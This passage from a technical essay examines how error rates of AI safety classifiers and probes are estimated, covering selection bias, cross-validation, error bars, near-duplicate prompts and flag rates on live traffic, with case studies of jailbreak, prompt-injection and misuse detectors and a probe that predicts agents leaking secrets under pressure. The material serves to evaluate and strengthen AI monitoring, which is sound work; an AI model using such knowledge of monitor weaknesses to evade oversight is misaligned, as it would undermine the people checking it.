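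With 40 samples, the standard error of a 50% error rate is 7.9 points. The 12.2-point gap for shrunken centroids is therefore about what one would expect from choosing the best of ten independent candidates, and the 8.3-point gap for the support vector machine is about what one would expect from the best of four. Varma and Simon searched a wide grid of settings for the support vector machine, so most of its candidates must have behaved almost identically. Counting the settings tried would greatly overstate the effect of choosing the best one.

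The gap is much smaller on larger datasets. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared two protocols on 13 benchmark datasets, most of them with several hundred items. In one, they tuned a classifier's two settings once on all the data and then cross-validated it with those settings fixed. In the other, they retuned the settings inside every fold. Tuning outside the folds made the error look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with a median of 0.20. A bias of that size is harmless for many purposes, but Cawley and Talbot note that such biases are often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

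The bias is also small when one candidate is far better than the rest, because chance then rarely determines which one is selected. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a paper on predicting chemical properties, notes that selection bias may be negligible when someone compares only a few stable models, and that the optimism from selection and the pessimism from smaller training sets can cancel. Nobody can know in advance where they will cancel, so when a tuned cross-validation figure turns out to be right, it is by luck.

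### When nesting is worth the trouble

Cawley later co-wrote the main objection to nesting. In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) asked whether nesting leads to a better choice of algorithm than "flat" cross-validation, which tunes and compares on the same folds. They tried 12 algorithms on 115 two-class datasets. The two methods picked the same algorithm 62% of the time, compared with 8% for random choice. Among the three algorithms that did best overall, the methods agreed 71% of the time. When they disagreed, the difference in accuracy on new data between the two chosen algorithms was typically smaller than the ordinary error in estimating it.

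Selection only requires ranking the best candidate first. If flat cross-validation overstates every candidate's performance by two points, the best one still ranks first.

Wainer and Cawley tested algorithms with one to three settings each, and they are less confident that their result holds for deep networks or for comparisons between methods with very different numbers of settings. None of the datasets came from text classification. The overall ranking of the algorithms also differed between flat and nested cross-validation. Gradient boosting, which had the most settings, came first under flat and third under nested. They suspect that the extra setting gave it more opportunity to fit noise.

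Their result concerns which model to pick, and they agree that the flat error estimate is optimistic. A developer can reasonably use flat cross-validation to choose among a few classifiers and then measure the winner on separate prompts. But the study doesn't support reporting the winner's cross-validation score as its error rate.

Tsamardinos and colleagues offer a cheaper way to correct the printed figure. Their method, bootstrap bias corrected cross-validation, needs only the out-of-fold predictions that flat cross-validation has already produced:

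```
make a table: one row per prompt, one column per candidate,
    each cell holding the candidate's out-of-fold prediction
repeat 1,000 times:
    draw as many rows as the table has, at random with replacement
    find the best candidate on the drawn rows
    measure that candidate on the rows not drawn
report: the average of the 1,000 measurements
```

Each bootstrap round selects the best candidate on a resample of the prompts, then tests it on the prompts left out, about 37% of the total. The method trains no new classifiers. In simulations with 20 to 1,000 samples and 50 to 2,000 candidates, the uncorrected accuracy estimate was too high in every setting, by as much as 17 percentage points, and the excess shrank toward zero as the sample grew. Nested cross-validation was nearly unbiased. The bootstrap correction was more pessimistic than nested cross-validation by 1.3 points on average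 and by 3.4 points in the worst case, which had 20 samples. On nine real datasets with 610 candidates, the uncorrected estimates were again too optimistic at 100 samples or fewer.

The developer can adapt this to error rates under a cap by filling the table with decisions instead of scores. Each round of cross-validation sets a threshold for each candidate on its own calibration prompts and records "flagged" or "not flagged" for each prompt in the test fold. Decisions from different folds are comparable even if the scores aren't. Ten candidates require 50 trainings for the table and one more for the shipped classifier, compared with 256 for full nesting.

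### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

A large laboratory can often avoid cross-validation by keeping separate training, validation and test sets. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) did this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the internal activations of a language model, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it takes very little compute to run.

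For each probe design, they trained 100 copies with different seeds. They set each copy's threshold to minimise a weighted sum of error rates on the validation prompts, with false alarms on ordinary traffic weighted most heavily. They kept the copy with the lowest validation error and measured it on the test set. The training, validation and test sets share no prompts, so the test data influenced neither the threshold nor the choice of seed. The test error therefore avoids the downward bias in the selected copy's validation error, which was chosen as the lowest of 100.

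In their published figures for ten designs, the copy that did best on validation data had a test error 0.008 lower on average than the median copy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the copy with the lowest test error instead would have given an apparent gain of 0.021. Some of the extra 0.013 may be real, because the test prompts come from different sources than the validation prompts and some copies may suit them better. But a developer who chose the copy by its test error could not tell how much.

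Kramár and colleagues also met the best-of-many problem when they used AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to write and improve programs, to design probes. It generated about 2,500 designs and scored each on validation data. They believe that much of the early improvement came from "climbing randomness", and the resulting designs gained less on the test set than on the validation set. They reduced the problem by averaging each design's score over several seeds.

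The test data did play a part in one set of results, those for cascades that combine the probe with a full Gemini model. The probe clears prompts that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one, and Gemini judges the uncertain cases in between. Kramár and colleagues swept the thresholds and plotted the outcome on the test data, which they defend on the ground that "we're sweeping over one parameter only".

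The defence fails as a general rule. The worthless classifier described earlier had only one threshold, yet picking its best value on 200 items produced a Youden index of 0.08 when the true value was zero. The inflation depends on how many meaningfully different results the sweep passes through and how much they differ by chance.

A more specific problem with the sweep is that a cascade chosen at the lowest point on the curve will always look at least as good as both of its parts. The sweep runs from sending nothing to Gemini, which is the probe alone, to sending everything, which is Gemini alone, and the lowest point can't be above either end.

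To see the size of the effect, suppose the probe and Gemini disagree on 100 of 1,000 attack prompts, each is right on 50 of them, and the probe's score is unrelated to which one is right. As a single cut-off moves through the prompts, the error rate follows a random walk that starts and ends at the same value. On average, the best point on that walk has about 6 fewer errors than either end, a gain of 0.6 percentage points, although the cascade has no real advantage. If two cut-offs move separately, the spurious gain can be up to twice as large.

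Choosing cut-offs on the test data weakens some claims more than others. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower test error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Luck in choosing the cut-offs could not create a fiftyfold saving, so the practical case for cascades is sound. The claim that the cascade is more accurate than Flash is much weaker. Its advantage is small, they warn that most of the error bars overlap, and those error bars don't allow for choosing the cut-offs on the test data. They could have chosen the cut-offs on the available validation set and reported a single test result for each cascade.

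### Gate AI's single threshold

Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *GATE AI*, evaluate their own company's jailbreak and prompt-injection detector on 16 public benchmarks with 12,111 items. They criticise rivals for tuning a separate threshold on each benchmark, and use one threshold for all 16.

Their five-fold cross-validation starts much like FIT. In each round they set aside 15% of the training data, use it to decide when to stop training and to pick the threshold with the best F1, and then test on the held-out fold.

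| Fold | Threshold chosen | F1 on the held-out fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 98.61% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 98.68% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 98.48% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 98.64% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 98.60% |

Goehausen and Sousa describe the thresholds as tightly clustered, which is hard to accept when they range from 0.20 to 0.65. The F1 values do cluster, which shows that the curve is nearly flat. The folds' scores may also be on slightly different scales.

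As with the depression questionnaire's Youden index, F1 can stay nearly constant across folds while the error rates vary. A baseline figure in the paper implies that about 73% of the items are attacks, so each fold has roughly 650 benign items and 1,770 attacks. If one threshold produces ten more false alarms and ten fewer misses than another, F1 hardly changes, but the FPR rises by 1.5 percentage points. Goehausen and Sousa don't give the FPR for each fold, and it is the figure most likely to vary.

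The headline results, an F1 of 97.4%, a recall of 95.4% and an FPR of 1.0%, use a different threshold. Goehausen and Sousa describe searching a grid of thresholds on the pooled out-of-fold predictions for the best F1 with an FPR of at most 1%, then computing the headline rates from those same predictions. Their results section and conclusion describe the selection in the same way. In one passage, however, they contradict this by writing that the threshold came from the inner validation data, "without seeing the per-source rows it is scored on".

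So the headline threshold was chosen on the same data used to evaluate it, and the reported FPR of 1.0% only reflects the cap. The resulting bias is probably slight. With about 3,260 benign items, the cap allows 32 flags, and for a single frozen detector the expected true FPR would be 33/3,261, or 1.01%. Recall is also little affected, as it usually is under a cap. But the threshold was chosen on the mixed scores of five detectors, and the evaluation can't show whether it gives the shipped detector an FPR near 1%. Applying the cap inside each fold would have partly tested this.

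They also report results at a threshold of 0.50, the median of the five in the table. This is cleaner but still depends on the test data. Each item is held out in one fold and belongs to the training part in the other four, where it has a 15% chance each time of landing in the slice used to pick the threshold. About 48% of the items will therefore have been used to set at least one of the five thresholds. Cawley and Talbot found that a similar practice, taking the median of settings from five training sets, made error rates look better on 11 of their 13 benchmarks. It did so even in a simulation where no test item was reused, because a median of five choices varies less than the single choice a user would make. The effect is small for Gate AI, whose pooled F1 at 0.50 is 98.7%, compared with an average of 98.6% for the five properly separated figures.

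The comparisons with competitors deserve less trust. To match a competitor's published FPR, Goehausen and Sousa choose a new threshold on each benchmark and measure F1 on the same items. They acknowledge that this is "double-dipping" and slightly overstates the result. They add bootstrap intervals and count a competitor's score inside the interval as a tie. That may be adequate on large benchmarks, but some are small, such as BIPIA, a set of malicious instructions hidden in other content, where they used 125 items. There, their detector trails the best competitor by 7.8 points of F1 at the global threshold and leads by 3.9 after retuning to an FPR of zero.

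Their main comparison table adds a second layer of selection. Apart from a separate column for the rival Lakera Guard, it shows a matched result only where retuning improves their detector's score. Bootstrap intervals around the printed results cannot correct for the omitted ones.

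## How uncertain a cross-validated error rate is

A cross-validated FNR of 20% needs an error bar, and the usual calculations often make it too narrow. Treating the 300 harmful prompts as independent tests of one fixed classifier gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points. The true standard error can be noticeably larger because the classifier is retrained for every fold, and near-copies among the prompts can more than double it. A developer who averages over 100 random splits and applies the textbook formula can report a standard error three or four times too small.

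### Prompts, splits and seeds

If the developer repeated the whole process, the measured FNR would change because the collected prompts, the random division into folds and the training seed would all be different.

Repeating the cross-validation with new random divisions and averaging the results reduces only the variation from splitting. Suppose the prompts contribute a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the split 1.0 and the seed 0.8, where the last two figures are invented. If the three are independent, their variances add, so a single run has a standard error of √(2.3² + 1.0² + 0.8²), or 2.6 points. Averaging 100 divisions with the same seed lowers this to 2.4 points, and thousands more would hardly change it. Using a new seed each time also reduces the seed's contribution to the reported figure, but the shipped classifier still comes from one seed, and its FNR can differ from that average.

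Repeating cross-validation with new splits barely improves the FPR estimate for the frozen classifier with a 1% cap on false positives. Each round of five-fold cross-validation sets the threshold at the 17th highest of 1,600 benign scores. If no scores tie, the number of flags in the test folds depends only on how the prompts were split, and a new split typically changes the cross-validated FPR by a little under 0.1 percentage points. The average over many splits approaches 17/1,601, or 1.06%, for any classifier. The true FPR of the shipped threshold has a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so repeating the splits reduces the typical error only from about 0.24 points to 0.23. Reducing it further requires more benign prompts.

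Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error*, separate the variation due to the test items from the variation due to the training items. For stable methods such as linear regression, the test items usually contribute more. They also point out that none of the interval methods they review formally accounts for the seed.

### Why the folds are not independent

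In five-fold cross-validation, any two training sets share three of their four folds. Each prompt is used to test one classifier and to train the other four. If the developer's 300 harmful prompts include few examples of some kind of attack, all five classifiers will be weak on it, and all five error rates will be too high. The ordinary standard error does not account for this shared variation.

Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, describe the problem with three numbers. The variance of a single error is a₁, the covariance of two errors in the same fold is a₂, and the covariance of two errors in different folds is a₃. For n items in K equal folds, the variance of the average error is

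[a₁ + (n/K − 1)a₂ + (n − n/K)a₃] / n

The ordinary formula includes only a₁/n. The other two terms can matter even when the covariances are tiny, because each error is paired with many others. With 300 harmful prompts and an FNR of 20%, a₁ is 0.16. A correlation of 0.005 between every pair of errors would raise the standard error from 2.3 to 3.6 percentage points, and nobody could detect a correlation that small from the results.

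Bengio and Grandvalet's main theorem is that no formula applied to a single run of K-fold cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every possible distribution of data. Part of the intuition is that a positive a₃ moves the error rates of all five folds up or down together, so the differences between folds do not reveal it. Within one run, five error rates that are high by chance look the same as five ordinary ones from a worse training procedure. The theorem does not rule out approximations, or methods that run cross-validation more than once.

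### A hundred random splits

Instead of folds, a developer might use 100 random splits, training on 90% of the prompts and testing on 10% each time, and average the 100 error rates. Each test set has 30 harmful prompts, so the measured FNRs might have a standard deviation of 7 points. Dividing by √100 gives a standard error of 0.7 points, which is too small because the 3,000 test results come from the same 300 harmful prompts, each tested about ten times. Even for a fixed classifier, the FNR measured on 300 independent harmful prompts would have a standard error of 2.3 points.

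Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, criticise common significance tests for ignoring the variation that comes from the choice of training set. Their corrected formula for J random splits multiplies the observed variance by

1/J + (test items)/(training items)

instead of 1/J. For 100 splits of 90/10, the factor is 1/100 + 1/9, or 0.121, instead of 0.01. The standard error is then 7 × √0.121, or 2.4 points, about 3.5 times the naive figure.

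The 1/9 comes from an assumption about how correlated the splits' results are. If any two results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average over J splits is 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) times their expected sample variance. Two random test sets, each containing 10% of the prompts, share a tenth of their prompts on average, so the correction sets ρ to 0.1, which makes ρ/(1 − ρ) equal to 1/9. The corrected figure can still be too small because it ignores any further correlation from the overlapping training sets.

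The standard error would be 2.7 points with 25 splits and 2.3 with infinitely many, so there is little reason to run hundreds. The derivation assumes that test sets overlap at random. In K-fold cross-validation they don't overlap at all, so a developer shouldn't simply apply the same factor to the variation between five folds.

### The number of folds

The number of folds hardly matters for the threshold step alone. Cross-validation overstates the shipped threshold's expected FPR by about 0.01 points with five folds and about 0.05 points with two, both small compared with the standard deviation of 0.23 points.

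The number of folds matters more when every round also retrains the classifier. Suppose the error rate is a + b/n, where a is the rate with unlimited training data and b/n is the excess from training on only n items. With K folds, each training set has n(K − 1)/K items, so cross-validation overstates the error by the excess divided by K − 1. If the developer's 20% consists of an unavoidable 16% and an excess of 4 points, the overstatement is 4 points with two folds, 1 point with five and 0.4 points with ten. The bias with two folds would be larger than the 2.3-point standard error.

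Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested a method that trains on half the data at a time. Its 95% intervals for random forests contained the true error about 90% of the time on small datasets and much less often on large ones, because the intervals narrowed as the data grew but the bias from training on half of it remained. Five or ten folds are a sensible default, and ten are worth the extra computing when the classifier is still improving quickly with more data.

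### A second layer of cross-validation

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation: what does it estimate and how well does it do it?*, study both the error rate that cross-validation estimates and the error bar around the estimate. They prove that, for ordinary linear regression with given inputs and normally distributed noise, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the true error of the model trained on the same data.

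The cross-validated error depends only on the residuals, the differences between the observed and fitted outcomes. The model's true error depends only on its fitted coefficients, which in this setting are independent of the residuals. Cross-validating on a second dataset with the same inputs and fresh noise would therefore estimate the first model's true error just as accurately. Cross-validation is better understood as estimating the average error of models trained on many datasets of this kind.

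The theorem covers only this simple kind of regression. In simulations of logistic regression, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani found that the cross-validated error was weakly correlated with the trained model's own error, so it gave some information about that particular model.

Their example of a bad error bar comes from a logistic regression with 90 items and 1,000 features, only four of which matter. Intervals designed to miss the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. They expect the ordinary intervals to do better with more items per feature and stronger regularisation, which limits the size of the model's weights. A linear classifier trained on 4,096 numbers per prompt would also have more features than prompts here, so its intervals may be too narrow as well.

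To widen the intervals by the right amount, they compare cross-validation with a fold it hasn't used:

```
repeat many times, with a new random division into 5 folds:
    for each fold:
        set this fold aside
        run ordinary cross-validation on the other 4 folds
        train once on those 4 folds and test on the fold set aside
        A = (cross-validated error − error on the fold set aside)²
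        B = estimated variance of the error on the fold set aside
squared error of cross-validation = average of A − average of B
standard error = √(4/5 × that squared error)
```

A overestimates cross-validation's own error because the error rate on the held-out fold is also noisy. Subtracting B corrects for that noise. The factor of 4/5 adjusts for running the cross-validation on four fifths of the data.

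If the FNR is 20% and each fold holds 60 harmful prompts, B averages about 27 squared points. If A averaged 37, the squared error would be 10, and the standard error would be √8, or 2.8 points, compared with 2.3 from the ordinary formula. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani also subtract an estimate of the bias caused by smaller training sets, and don't let the standard error fall below the ordinary one. The resulting interval is for the error of the model trained on all the data, even though cross-validation estimates the average error more precisely.

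In a version of their 90-item example, the widened intervals were about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary ones and missed the true error 13% of the time, compared with 28% for the ordinary ones. A single split with 20% of the items held out for testing gave intervals more than twice as wide as the ordinary ones, but the intervals from the split still missed the true error 16% of the time.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's nested cross-validation mainly estimates how wide the interval around an error rate should be. It shares its name with a selection procedure that produces an error rate, but it chooses nothing in its inner loop. If a developer tunes a classifier on all the data and then runs this scheme, the interval will be wider but the error rate will still be optimistic. Repeating the tuning every time the scheme trains a classifier fixes this.

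Nested cross-validation takes a lot of computation. In *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, Cao and Stringer (2026) count 3,000 trainings for five folds and the 200 repetitions that Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani used. If each training included its own cross-validated search over ten candidates, the total would exceed 100,000.

Cao and Stringer need to train some models only once. In ridge regression and smoothing splines, the fitted values are a fixed matrix H times the outcomes. Multiplying a group's ordinary residuals by (I − H_g)⁻¹ gives the errors the model would have made on that group if it had been trained without it, where H_g is the block of H for that group and I is the identity matrix. Matrix algebra on a single fit therefore replaces all 3,000 trainings. This saves the most time when there are many folds, but retraining can be faster when there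 are few.

The published method covers only squared error. The same identity gives the score each prompt would have received if left out of training. A developer who used ridge regression as a classifier could in principle count false positives and misses from these scores, but fine-tuned language models have no such shortcut.

### Thirteen interval methods compared

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues compared 13 methods for computing confidence intervals for a model's error. They used 19 data sources, seven learning algorithms and datasets of 100 to 10,000 items, and usually repeated each experiment 500 times. For each method, they recorded how often its 95% intervals contained the true error and how wide the intervals were. They ran the slowest methods only on the smaller datasets.

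| Method | Trainings needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval from K-fold cross-validation | 5 or 10 | Narrow, and somewhat too narrow on average; worst for decision trees |
| Single 90/10 split | 1 | Contained the true error about 91% of the time; clearly wider than the others |
| Nadeau and Bengio's corrected random splits | 25 | Recommended for more than about 100 items |
| Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's scheme | Several hundred | Recommended for up to about 100 items |

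The ordinary interval did much better here than in the 90-item example of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani. The two findings are compatible because that example has eleven times as many features as items, while most of these datasets had far more items than features. Every method's intervals contained the particular model's error about as often as the average error, which suggests that the difference between the two seldom matters for an interval.

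When Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues cut Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani's scheme to three repetitions to save computing time, it did notably worse for tuned models, especially a neural network. Even the best methods tended to do worse when training was more random.

For the developer's FNR, 25 random 90/10 splits with the Nadeau–Bengio correction are a good choice, because they need few trainings and this evidence supports them. The recommendation is weaker for an FPR near 1%. Each test set would have 200 benign prompts and about two flags, which is too few for a symmetric interval to fit well. The comparison also measured overall error, on tabular datasets where the rarer class made up at least a quarter of the items.

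Measures such as F1 pose a different problem because they are not averages of one error per item. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues write that corrected random splits could handle them in theory but that the scheme of Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani could not. However, Sun and Tibshirani (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for the Cox Model Test Error from Cross-Validation*, had already adapted the scheme to one such measure, the share of patient pairs that a survival model ranks correctly. They replaced the variance B with a jackknife estimate, based on how much each patient influences the result. In their simulations, the adapted intervals had the intended coverage and the ordinary ones did not. A similar change might work for F1.

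### Choosing the threshold again in every resample

A bootstrap imitates the collection of new data by drawing items at random, with replacement, from the data at hand. If the threshold came from those data, the developer should choose it again in every resample. Pramod and colleagues used a bootstrap of this kind in their benchmark of misuse monitors. For a frozen classifier with a cap on false positives, it could look like this:

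```
repeat 2,000 times:
    draw 2,000 benign and 300 harmful prompts, with replacement
    choose the threshold on the drawn benign prompts, by the original rule
    record its FPR on the original 2,000 benign prompts
    record its FNR on the drawn harmful prompts
report: the range of the middle 95% of each rate
```

The bootstrap has to measure the FPR on the original prompts. The rule sets the threshold to give an FPR close to 1.0% on the drawn prompts every time, so an interval based on those would have almost no width. On the original prompts, the FPR's standard deviation is a little over 0.2 points, close to the 0.23 from the exact formula. That formula is simpler for this rule, so the bootstrap is more useful for the FNR and for rules that have no formula.

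The recorded FNRs vary because each resample has different harmful prompts and a different threshold. We again assume that benign and harmful scores follow bell curves of equal width, with a recall of 80% at a true FPR of 1%. Near that point, a change of 0.1 points in the FPR changes recall by about 1 point. Variation in the threshold therefore contributes a standard error of about 2.4 points, and variation in the harmful prompts contributes 2.3. Combined in quadrature, these give a standard error of 3.3 points.

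The standard error to report depends on the claim. The FNR of the shipped threshold has a standard error of 2.3 points, because that threshold is fixed. If the claim is that the classifier has "80% recall at 1% FPR", the standard error is 3.3 points, because the threshold that gives a true 1% FPR is not known exactly. Collecting 20,000 benign prompts would reduce this to 2.4 points, even with no new harmful prompts. To compare two classifiers, the developer can test both on the same prompts in each resample and record the difference in recall, so that prompts difficult for both add less noise.

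For a rule that maximises F1 or the Youden index, the same resamples can estimate the optimism, which is how much the original same-data score overstates the classifier's performance. The developer measures each newly chosen threshold on the drawn prompts and on the original ones, then averages the difference. The range of scores on the drawn prompts needs a correction before it can serve as the error bar, because choosing the threshold on those prompts inflates the scores a second time.

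Resampling finished scores does not measure variation from training. If the developer retrains the classifier in each resample, randomly dividing the resample would put copies of the same prompt in both the training and test parts. Testing each classifier on the prompts its resample left out avoids this problem.

### Near-copies

Real datasets often contain near-duplicates. Suppose the developer made the 300 harmful prompts by writing ten variations on each of 30 templates, such as a role-play or a request disguised as fiction. If the classifier misses one variation, it will probably miss others from the same template. If the FNR is 20% and the correlation between misses within a template is 0.5, a classifier that misses one variation has a 60% chance of missing another from the same template.

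When items come in equal groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between items in the same group, the variance of their average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Here m is 10 and ρ is 0.5, so the variance is 5.5 times as large. The 300 prompts therefore carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the standard error is 5.4 percentage points instead of 2.3. A 95% error bar around 20% would run from about 9% to 31%.

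Writing more variations of each template hardly helps. With 20 per template, the developer would have 600 prompts, equivalent to about 57 independent ones, and even unlimited variations would be equivalent to only 60. Adding another 30 templates with ten variations each would raise the equivalent number to 109.

Unequal group sizes increase the uncertainty further. When sizes differ, m in the formula becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of prompts. If one template supplied 155 of the 300 prompts and the other 29 supplied five each, the set would give about as much information as seven independent prompts.

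The developer can estimate the standard error without knowing the correlation. If the groups are equal in size, the standard error is the standard deviation of the 30 templates' FNRs divided by √30. In this example the standard deviation would be about 30 points, which again gives a standard error of 5.4 points.

Near-copies among the benign prompts make the threshold less certain too. If the 2,000 benign prompts came from 200 templates with ten variations each, the 20 permitted flags might all come from two or three templates. With the same correlation of 0.5 between flags, the standard deviation of the true FPR would rise from 0.23 to about 0.5 percentage points.

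If cross-validation puts variations of a template in both the training and test folds, the classifier can learn to recognise the template, and the measured FNR will be lower than it would be on a new template. Error bars don't cover this bias. The developer should therefore keep all variations of a template in the same fold, with six of the 30 templates in each of five folds, and also keep templates whole when setting aside prompts for calibration. Random 90/10 splits should train on 27 templates and test on three. A bootstrap should draw templates with replacement and include all the variations of each one it draws.

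Prompts built from the same template are easy to keep together when the developer wrote the template. Paraphrases from a language model, successive messages from one user and popular jailbreaks copied between public datasets also form groups, but the developer may have to search for similar text to find them. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues tested only independent items, and Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani left dependent data to future work, so neither study shows how well these intervals perform with 30 templates.

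## Whether the figure holds for deployed traffic

Every method so far divides or resamples the developer's own 2,300 prompts, so its estimates hold for deployed traffic only if that traffic resembles those prompts. If it doesn't, the error rates can change by far more than the 0.05 points of optimism in the developer's FPR. Measuring on live traffic can reveal such a change in the FPR. It is much less informative about the FNR, because missed requests are hard to find and attackers change their prompts in response to the classifier.

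### The same classifiers on different requests

The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2025, had to block help with chemical weapons. One read the prompts and another read the replies. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in their own collection while staying within limits on false positives. Those limits applied to WildChat and to OR-Bench, a benchmark of prompts that models tend to refuse unnecessarily. The researchers then ran the classifiers on other harmless or mostly harmless material:

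| Material | Result |
|---|---|
| 5,000 conversations from Claude.ai | Refusals rose by 0.38 points |
| Chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam | 1.50% flagged |
| Chemistry questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science exam | 26.05% flagged |

The classifiers flagged GPQA chemistry questions 17 times as often as MMLU chemistry questions, although both sets are harmless. With 5,000 conversations, the standard error of the 0.38 points is roughly 0.09, so an ordinary error bar around it would not come near 26%. The figure is a fair average for Claude.ai users, few of whom ask graduate-level chemistry questions, but it would badly mislead a research chemist. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same recall, so the researchers attribute the problem mainly to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

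Repeating a random split does not show how a detector's performance may change on data from other sources. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained detectors on three random splits of three public datasets, chose each threshold on validation prompts and kept it fixed. Their detector based on the language model DeBERTa had an average macro-F1 (the mean of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts) of 0.93 on test prompts from the same datasets and 0.75 on prompts from two other datasets. The standard deviation between splits was only 0.03 to 0.04.

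Akinrele and Gowda also report recall at a false positive rate of 1% for every test set, but they choose a new threshold on each one. Those figures measure how well a detector ranks prompts, and a user with one fixed threshold may do worse. One of the test sets has only 40 benign prompts, so a 1% cap allows no false positives.

### Measuring on live traffic

In a shadow deployment, a classifier scores real requests but its decisions don't affect users. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, and it flagged 0.05% of queries.

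The researchers set the thresholds of two of their earlier systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public dataset. On production traffic, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%, a nearly twofold difference that their equal rates on WildChat could not have predicted. Both rates were lower than on the public data, but the GPQA result shows that a change of material can also raise the rate greatly.

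Cross-validation estimates a procedure's average error rates on new prompts from the same source. A live measurement made after the threshold is fixed shows how that particular threshold performs on current traffic, including topics, languages and product features missing from the developer's dataset. It needs no correction for optimism unless the developer moves the threshold in response. With a million independent requests, chance matters little, since a flag rate of 0.05%, or 500 flags, has a standard error of about 0.002 percentage points.

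But the result can go out of date quickly. In *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers*, Pinelo, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) give an unusually well-documented example from outside AI safety, a classifier that detects underwater waves in satellite radar images. They fixed its threshold on development images and then scored a sealed test set once. The FPR on the test set was 0.34%. Precision was slightly higher than on the development images, so any optimism from choosing the threshold was too small to see.

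After the researchers had frozen the dataset, experts checked more images over about ten days. On those images, the FPR at the same threshold was 1.0%. The AUC, the chance that a random positive item scores above a random negative one, fell only from 0.993 to 0.987. The classifier still ranked images almost as well, but the old threshold no longer gave the old error rate. In full deployment that summer, recall was 67%, compared with 83% on the sealed set, and the AUC fell to 0.933. The experts mainly reviewed images with high scores, so the deployment figures don't come from a random sample. The evidence also comes from only one service over one summer, so it can't show how often a threshold's error rates change this much.

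### What a flag rate measures

Nobody has labelled most live requests as harmful or benign, so a shadow deployment measures a flag rate, which mixes the two error rates:

flag rate = (share of harmful requests × recall) + (share of benign requests × FPR)

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the FPR is 0.05% and recall is 90%. The share of harmful requests is an assumption, since Cunningham and colleagues don't give one. Among a million requests, 100 are harmful and the classifier catches 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 999,900 benign ones. Only 90 of the 590 flagged requests, or about 15%, are harmful, despite the low FPR.

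In the running example, 240 of the 260 prompts flagged in the developer's own data are harmful, so 92% of flags are right. In traffic with 1 harmful request in 10,000, the same 80% recall and 1% FPR would produce 80 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones per million requests, so fewer than 1% of flags would be right. Pinelo and colleagues saw a smaller drop with their service's previous classifier. Its precision was 79% when calculated for equal numbers of images with and without waves, but 19% in operation, where only about one image in twenty had waves.

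A flag rate alone also doesn't determine the FPR. If recall is 90%, a flag rate of 0.05% could mean an FPR of 0.050% with no harmful traffic, 0.041% with 1 harmful request in 10,000, or 0.005% with 5 in 10,000. The flag rate is an average of recall and the FPR, weighted by the shares of harmful and harmless traffic, so it can't be lower than the FPR unless the classifier is worse than chance. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a post about the same system, calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The post's wording is inaccurate, but it probably makes the classifier look slightly worse than it is.

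A developer can infer almost nothing about recall from the flag rate. In the example with a million requests, the flag rate is 0.059%. If the classifier missed every harmful request, the rate would be 0.050%, and a developer would probably attribute the difference to ordinary variation in traffic.

People can label the 590 flagged requests in a few days, which gives a good estimate of the FPR. Finding the ten missed requests among the other 999,410 is much harder. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 10% chance of finding even one. Reading the requests that scored just below the threshold is more efficient, but it overlooks any attack that received a very low score.

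### Queries, conversations and episodes

Anthropic's post describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop, but the older figure is the rise in refusals in a sample of conversations, while the newer one is the share of queries refused. If a conversation contains ten queries, and each has an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, about 0.5% of conversations will contain at least one flag. The new design also doesn't account for the whole drop. Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, with a threshold set on WildChat, and it refused only 0.073% of production queries.

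The choice of unit matters even more for AI agents, which may call a model dozens of times in one task. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) tested a probe on agents that each held a secret while another agent spent up to 20 rounds pressing them to reveal it. The probe reads the agent's internal activations before each call to the model and predicts whether that call will leak the secret. Raghav set the threshold to flag 5% of calls in control episodes, where nobody asked for the secret.

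In test episodes where the agent came under pressure but never gave in, the probe flagged 5.5% of calls, but 59% of those episodes contained at least one flag. The median episode had 23 scored calls. If each call had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, 69% of episodes of that length would contain at least one flag (1 − 0.95^23). The actual share is lower because flags cluster in the same episodes.

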